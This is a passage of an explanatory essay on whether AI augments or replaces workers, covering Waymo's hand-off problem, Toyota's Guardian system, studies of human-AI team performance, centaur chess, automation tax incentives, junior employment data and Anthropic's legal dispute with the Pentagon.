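There is a good case that the split has dissolved. IA and AI are no longer rival technologies, since the same model suggests a line of code to one developer and rewrites the whole program for another. Rival communities are also harder to find. An AI company now publishes statistics on augmentation, and researchers who start from the user's point of view write specifications for autonomous agents. Markoff told Synced that he had been looking for a way to bring IA and AI "back together", and that individual designers would have to do it. They largely have, but their products leave whoever uses them to choose between helping people and replacing them.

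The contrast still describes a difference that people notice and care about. Writing an article over 13 rounds of conversation differs from ordering one in a sentence, even when the same model produces both, because the writer has many chances to change the argument. In its June survey of about 9,700 regular users, Anthropic asked what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half wanted some version of working with AI on things that felt meaningful, and just over half wanted it to automate the tedious parts of their jobs. Many must have wanted both, which means they were applying Markoff's distinction to the tasks within their own jobs.

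The split is therefore still useful for asking who makes the decisions in a given task, which was always its clearest meaning. It is no longer much of a guide to what a product is, who built it or what tradition it came from. A user can change who decides with a setting, so the question has to be asked again for each task.

Markoff was still telling the story in his 2024 essay, after chatbots arrived. The paradox he repeated there has held up better than the contrast between the laboratories.

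In the same survey, the people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about what AI would do for their own pay, job security and chances of finding work. This may be partly because enthusiasts delegate more. But respondents overall were more worried about other people's jobs than their own, especially those of their junior colleagues. Over a third gave a junior colleague a more than 60 per cent chance of losing their job within a year. These answers are only predictions, and the respondents were Claude users, about 30 per cent of them in computing and mathematical jobs, so they don't represent workers in general.

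Employers so far report something milder, which fits the paradox in a different way. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. Anthropic itself has been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions while its agents' hours have grown. The developers who stay get more done with their agents, and the people who lose out may be applicants who were never hired, so neither the designer nor the user sees anyone replaced.

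Anthropic's economists make a similar allowance in their study of labour market impacts. When they estimate how exposed an occupation is to AI, they give full weight to tasks that people have fully automated and half weight to tasks that people do with Claude's help. The half is only a convention, but the right weight would be zero if augmentation posed no threat to anyone's job.

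## Can designers choose augmentation and keep to it?

Markoff told Bishop that our relationship with machines is "a designer's choice", and in 2016 he told Zicari that computer system designers will decide whether to replace people or augment them. But in the *Harper's* excerpt from his book, he wrote that it was increasingly possible, and "rational", to design people out of systems for the sake of performance and cost, which suggests that designers may not be entirely free to decide. Google's engineers first met a different obstacle when they tried to keep people in a system and the people stopped paying attention.

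### Drivers who stopped watching

Google at first wanted to sell a car that would drive itself on motorways and ask its driver to take over in tricky situations. John Krafcik, the head of Waymo, recalled that this seemed a quick way to get a product on the market (Arab News, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, 2017).

Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes how the company tested the idea. In autumn 2012 it lent Lexus cars to employees who had volunteered to use them on the motorway part of their commute. They drove to the motorway and merged themselves, then settled into one lane and switched on the self-driving feature. The company told them to pay attention all the time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew that a camera was filming them.

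The volunteers loved the cars. One woman found that she suddenly had the energy to exercise and cook dinner for her family. But another volunteer, travelling at 65 miles an hour, turned round to search the back seat for his laptop so that he could charge his phone. Arab News reports that others napped or put on makeup. Two former Google engineers remembered employees climbing into the back seat, climbing out of an open window and "smooching" while the car was moving, in an account quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026). (Waymo later dated the filmed tests to 2013, and Markoff put the commutes in early 2014, so there may have been several rounds.)

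Engineers call the difficulty of returning control to a person the *hand-off problem*. An alarm can wake a sleeping driver, but it solves only part of the problem. Waymo cited one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another in which some took up to 17. At 65 miles an hour a car covers nearly 500 feet in five seconds and more than a quarter of a mile in 17. Even a driver who grabs the wheel in time may not know what the surrounding cars are doing, which Krafcik called losing "contextual awareness".

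Making the car more reliable doesn't help much, because people quickly trust a machine once they see it work. A driver whose car needs help every five minutes has a reason to watch the road. If the car needs help only once a month, watching is very boring and almost always pointless, but the driver still has to be ready on that one occasion.

Krafcik said that a couple of days after the napping incident, the company decided to work only on cars that never need a driver. Google's *Just press go* announced prototypes with no steering wheel or pedals "because they don't need them", but for a while they did. *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes* (Urmson, 2015) explained that when the prototypes went onto public roads in 2015, each carried a trained safety driver with a removable steering wheel and pedals. Google had stopped trusting commuters to supervise the car but still trusted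 people whose job it was.

Google's engineers made a choice, as Markoff said designers do. They first chose to keep a human in the loop, then gave that up because of how their own colleagues behaved. Waymo says it was also attracted by the chance to carry people who can't drive, so the hand-off problem was probably not the only reason. Waymo's account is also convenient for a company that sells rides in driverless cars.

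### Toyota's guardian

Toyota's plan avoided the hand-off by reversing the roles, so that the person would always drive and the machine would monitor, which it can do without tiring. Toyota said it wasn't interested in developing fully autonomous cars, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Toyota invests $50 million to develop smarter human-driven car* (2015). Gill Pratt, who had run the Pentagon's robot contest, left to lead the research. Markoff told Robohub that Toyota wanted to design humans "in", and he told Bishop that its model was "much more realistic" than Google's.

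By 2019 Toyota called the system Guardian. Toyota Research Institute (2019) compared it to the controls of a modern fighter jet. The pilot moves the stick, and a computer translates the pilot's intention into thousands of small adjustments a second that keep the plane stable and within safe limits. Guardian would similarly blend the driver's actions with its own, so that control never passed abruptly between them.

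One of the institute's test cars, with a person driving, was caught up in a three-car crash on a Californian motorway. Nobody was hurt. Engineers used the car's recordings to recreate the crash on a test track and concluded that Guardian's best response would have been to accelerate out of the way.

The institute was also developing Chauffeur, a system that would drive without a person. Guardian was intended to protect people from their own mistakes, but it could work with a human driver or an autonomous system. Toyota promised to fit it as standard on the e-Palette, an electric shuttle for transport companies, as a backup for whatever self-driving system the buyer installed.

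Gardner Business Media's *Toyota Pushes Its Driver Assist System as Rival to Waymo* reported that Guardian was unlikely to be available until the early 2020s. Toyota (2025) put the e-Palette on sale in September 2025 and promised a version that could drive itself under certain conditions by fiscal 2027. The announcement didn't mention Guardian. Toyota's undated web page *Automated Driving* still describes Guardian as under development.

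Meanwhile Toyota partnered with Waymo, the company whose approach it had rejected. The two reached a preliminary agreement in April 2025. In October 2026 Toyota (2026) announced that it would build driverless electric cars for Waymo's ride-hailing service at a factory in Toyota City. The companies plan to begin testing the cars in Japan in 2027 and to send them to Britain and other markets later.

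Toyota hasn't abandoned augmentation. In November 2023, its researchers were still working on cars that keep the driver engaged. The Robot Report's *Toyota Research Institute emphasizes safety of AI-assisted driving* (2023) described an AI coach that talks to people as they learn to drive on a racetrack. Toyota has also sold a simpler guardian for years. By 2019, nearly every model it sold in the United States had automatic emergency braking, which leaves the driving to a person and brakes only when a crash is imminent.

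Still, Markoff expected Toyota's problem to be easier to solve than Google's, but Waymo already runs a large driverless service, while the full version of Guardian apparently remains a research project. The two systems were perhaps never as different technically as they looked. To steer around a crash, a system like Guardian has to perceive and predict traffic about as well as a driverless car does, so a company that can build one can also sell it as a driverless system.

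Pratt still believes that automation should amplify people. In *Developing Intelligent Machines for a Human-Centric Future* (2025), he traced this philosophy to Toyota's beginnings as a loom maker. Each loom used to need someone to watch for broken threads. Toyota's looms detected breaks and raised a flag, so one person could look after many of them. Pratt said this helped Japan when workers were scarce. The looms are also an early example of Markoff's paradox, because a mill making the same amount of cloth as before would need far fewer people.

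### When the pair does worse than the machine

A designer who keeps the person in the loop alert and trying hard still needs to know whether that person improves the result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons in all.

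They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23.

Most of the experiments resembled one in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent. With the AI's advice, people reached 69 per cent, which was much better than they did alone but still worse than the AI alone.

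Out of every hundred reviews, the AI judges 73 correctly and 27 wrongly. Each review is either real or fake, so overruling the AI either spoils a right answer or corrects a wrong one. To end up with 69 right, people must have spoiled four more answers than they corrected. Overruling the AI at random would spoil 2.7 answers for each one corrected, so to break even, people have to be 2.7 times as likely to overrule the AI when it is wrong as when it is right. Improving on the AI by checking its answers gets harder as the AI gets more accurate. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, people have to be 19 times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right just to break even.

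People can manage this when they know more than the machine. In another task from the same experiment, identifying birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people alone scored 81 and the two together scored 90. Across the studies, Vaccaro and colleagues found that the pair beat either one alone by 0.46 when people were the better partner, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

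In that second group of studies, people also improved the most with AI compared with working alone, by 0.74. The tools that help workers most therefore tend to be ones that would do better alone. Markoff's paradox was about employment, but it seems to apply to performance too.

The result may not apply to all work. About 85 per cent of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed list of options. In the roughly 10 per cent that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the pair beat the better partner by 0.19 on average, but with only 34 comparisons this could be chance. Nearly all the systems left the final decision to a person, and only three experiments assigned each part of a task to whichever partner was better at it. The researchers also left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, which is where Engelbart would have looked for the greatest benefits.

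Another concern is that the experiments predate the most capable language models and mostly tested programs that sort things into categories, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out. But the result held in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update from the same research group. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the pair fell short of the better partner by 0.35.

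Some partnerships do better than these averages suggest. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model and a standard ordering formula scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of two alternatives: people using the formula without the model, and the model using it without people. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of diagnoses by medical professionals and five AI models, based on more than 2,100 short case descriptions. Groups that combined people and AI did best, particularly on open-ended questions. A group can pool its members' answers, so nobody has to know exactly when to overrule the AI.

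A designer who wants to keep people in a system can therefore usefully give them the parts of the job that they do better than the AI. But the division of labour needs revising whenever the AI improves, and the person's share may get smaller each time. Many designers have tried adding an explanation or a confidence score to the AI's advice, which made no significant difference on average in the 2024 analysis.

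### What happened to the chess teams

For years chess was the favourite example of a successful partnership between people and machines. Garry Kasparov introduced this form of chess in 1998, when he and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Kasparov (2010) explained in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, an essay for The New York Review of Books, that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

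In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers and had grandmasters among its entrants. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing the machines and comparing the moves they suggested. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Engelbart had similar beliefs about tools, training and methods.

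The amateurs' advantage disappeared as chess programs improved. In correspondence chess, where players may consult computers, nearly every game at the top level is now a draw, because everyone has access to much the same excellent advice and a person can add little to it.

In 2016, Rosenberg and Markoff reported in The New York Times that the Pentagon was still using human-computer chess teams as a model for combining soldiers with automated weapons, an approach it called "centaur warfighting". By then, human mistakes had been losing these teams games for years. People may stay useful for longer in war, because it is less predictable than chess and its aims are open to dispute. But the history of chess suggests that a partnership can work well for a few years and then stop being worthwhile.

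### The incentive to automate

Designers also need someone to pay for their work. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argued in *The Turing Trap* that researchers, executives and governments have too strong an incentive to prefer machines that imitate people. Researchers like to measure a machine against human performance. Executives find it easier to put a machine into an existing job than to invent a new way of working. Governments often tax wages more heavily than equipment.

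Brynjolfsson asked readers to imagine that the mythical inventor Daedalus had built machines able to do every job in ancient Greece, including herding sheep, making pots and weaving tunics. Nobody would have needed to work, but the Greeks would still have had an ancient Greek standard of living, without vaccines or aeroplanes. Brynjolfsson thought most of the gains since then had come from doing new things, so a technology that only copies what people already do misses the larger gains.

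The trap works through bargaining power. Workers whose skills complement a machine can ask for a share of what they produce with it, because the machine's owner needs them, but workers whom the machine replaces have nothing to bargain with. If enough people lose their bargaining power, they may also lose the political influence they would need to change the policy.

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at between 25.5 and 33.5 per cent, but equipment and software at only about 5 per cent after the tax cuts of 2017. As a simplified example, suppose a person would do a job for $70 after tax and the owner of a machine would do it for $80 after tax. If labour is taxed at 30 per cent and the machine at 5 per cent, the employer has to pay $100 for the person and about $84 for the machine.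 The employer chooses the machine, although the person would have been cheaper without taxes.

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" technology for automation that displaces workers but does little to raise productivity. Self-checkout tills are a common example, since the customer does most of the cashier's work.

In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2023) proposed policies to steer technology toward complementing workers. They wanted equal taxes on employing people and owning machines, and public money for research on tools that help people do harder tasks. They also wanted the government to employ AI experts who could judge whether products sold to schools and hospitals complement the staff. These policies leave a role for the designers Markoff described but don't depend on the designers' consciences, because they would change what customers want to buy.

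Employing people is sometimes more profitable than automating their work, even without government intervention. Markoff told Robohub that Toyota had begun to put workers back into some of its manufacturing processes. A fully automated production line may be very reliable, but it doesn't improve, whereas skilled workers notice problems and suggest improvements. Toyota kept them because they were useful, which is a more dependable reason than goodwill, at least until machines can suggest the improvements.

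Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb disputed the idea of steering researchers away from automation. In *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023), they argued that automating one person's task can augment another person. London taxi drivers used to spend years memorizing the city's streets. Satellite navigation automated this skill, which allowed a great many people who could already drive to work as drivers. The experts lost their advantage over these newcomers, much as Kasparov lost his over Topalov when they played with computers.

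This is also a serious problem for Markoff, because a route map is an obvious case of augmentation if you think only of the person using it. The engineers who built it did not have to choose between helping people and replacing them, and they did both. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb therefore wanted to judge AI by its results rather than by whether its designers had set out to copy a human skill.

Their reply is stronger against subsidies for "augmenting" research than against equal taxes, because an official who awards grants has to guess in advance whom a tool will help, while removing a tax advantage for machines requires no such guess. The reply also offers little to taxi drivers who spent years learning the streets, since making a trade easier to enter can reduce inequality and still leave its most experienced workers worse off.

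### Young workers

The most discussed evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). They used records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Among software developers of that age, it had fallen by nearly 20 per cent from its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

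The three economists also used Anthropic's figures to classify occupations by how people used AI in them. Young people's employment fell where AI mostly automated tasks, but not where it mostly augmented workers. This is probably the best evidence that Markoff's distinction matters for employment. However, the figures describe how people used Claude, which had the same designers in every occupation, so whether it mostly automated or augmented depended on the work and on the people and firms using it.

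Critics pointed instead to the steep rise in interest rates in 2022 and to technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic and were cutting back just as ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same firm, so that a shock affecting the whole firm would cancel out. That helps, but it can't rule out that a firm stopped hiring junior developers in particular for ordinary financial reasons.

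Using broader data, Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025), at Yale's Budget Lab, found no discernible disruption of the American labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. Neither result directly contradicts the payroll study. A fall in hiring among people in their early twenties is too small to change the whole labour market much, and a survey of people with jobs misses applicants who were never hired.

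Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) supported the payroll study with the career histories of about 62 million American workers. Junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI relative to other firms, mainly because the adopters hired fewer people. Anthropic's 2026 study of labour market impacts found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but tentative signs that hiring of young people had slowed. That agrees with what employers using Claude have described.

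Markoff had stopped expecting a collapse in employment by the time his book came out, and there hasn't been one. But slower hiring is especially hard for a designer to prevent. Even if a tool helps a senior developer and requires approval at every step, the firm can still decide it doesn't need a trainee this year.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Markoff thought it would be "truly remarkable" for a Silicon Valley company to give up a profitable technology on moral grounds. Google came close in 2018, when thousands of its employees objected to a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. The company let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it removed that promise from its principles in February 2025.

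Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a harder test, because the company has kept to its position despite the consequences. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

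Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts and got opposite results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

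This is partly what Markoff thought so unlikely. Anthropic risked valuable government business over how a customer might use its product. But it didn't reject the technology. It still sells the same models to other customers, and it had been willing to work for the military. Its reasons also weren't all ethical in the same sense. It argued that mass surveillance would violate Americans' fundamental rights, but its main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that present models aren't reliable enough, which could change as the models improve.

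Markoff wanted designers to take responsibility for what their machines do to people. A designer's influence over an ordinary machine mostly ends when it is sold. A company that trains and updates an AI model can keep influencing what it will and won't do, which should make it easier to keep to a choice. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that this continuing influence was itself a security risk. Even if Anthropic eventually wins, the Pentagon can buy from a company that asks for fewer assurances.
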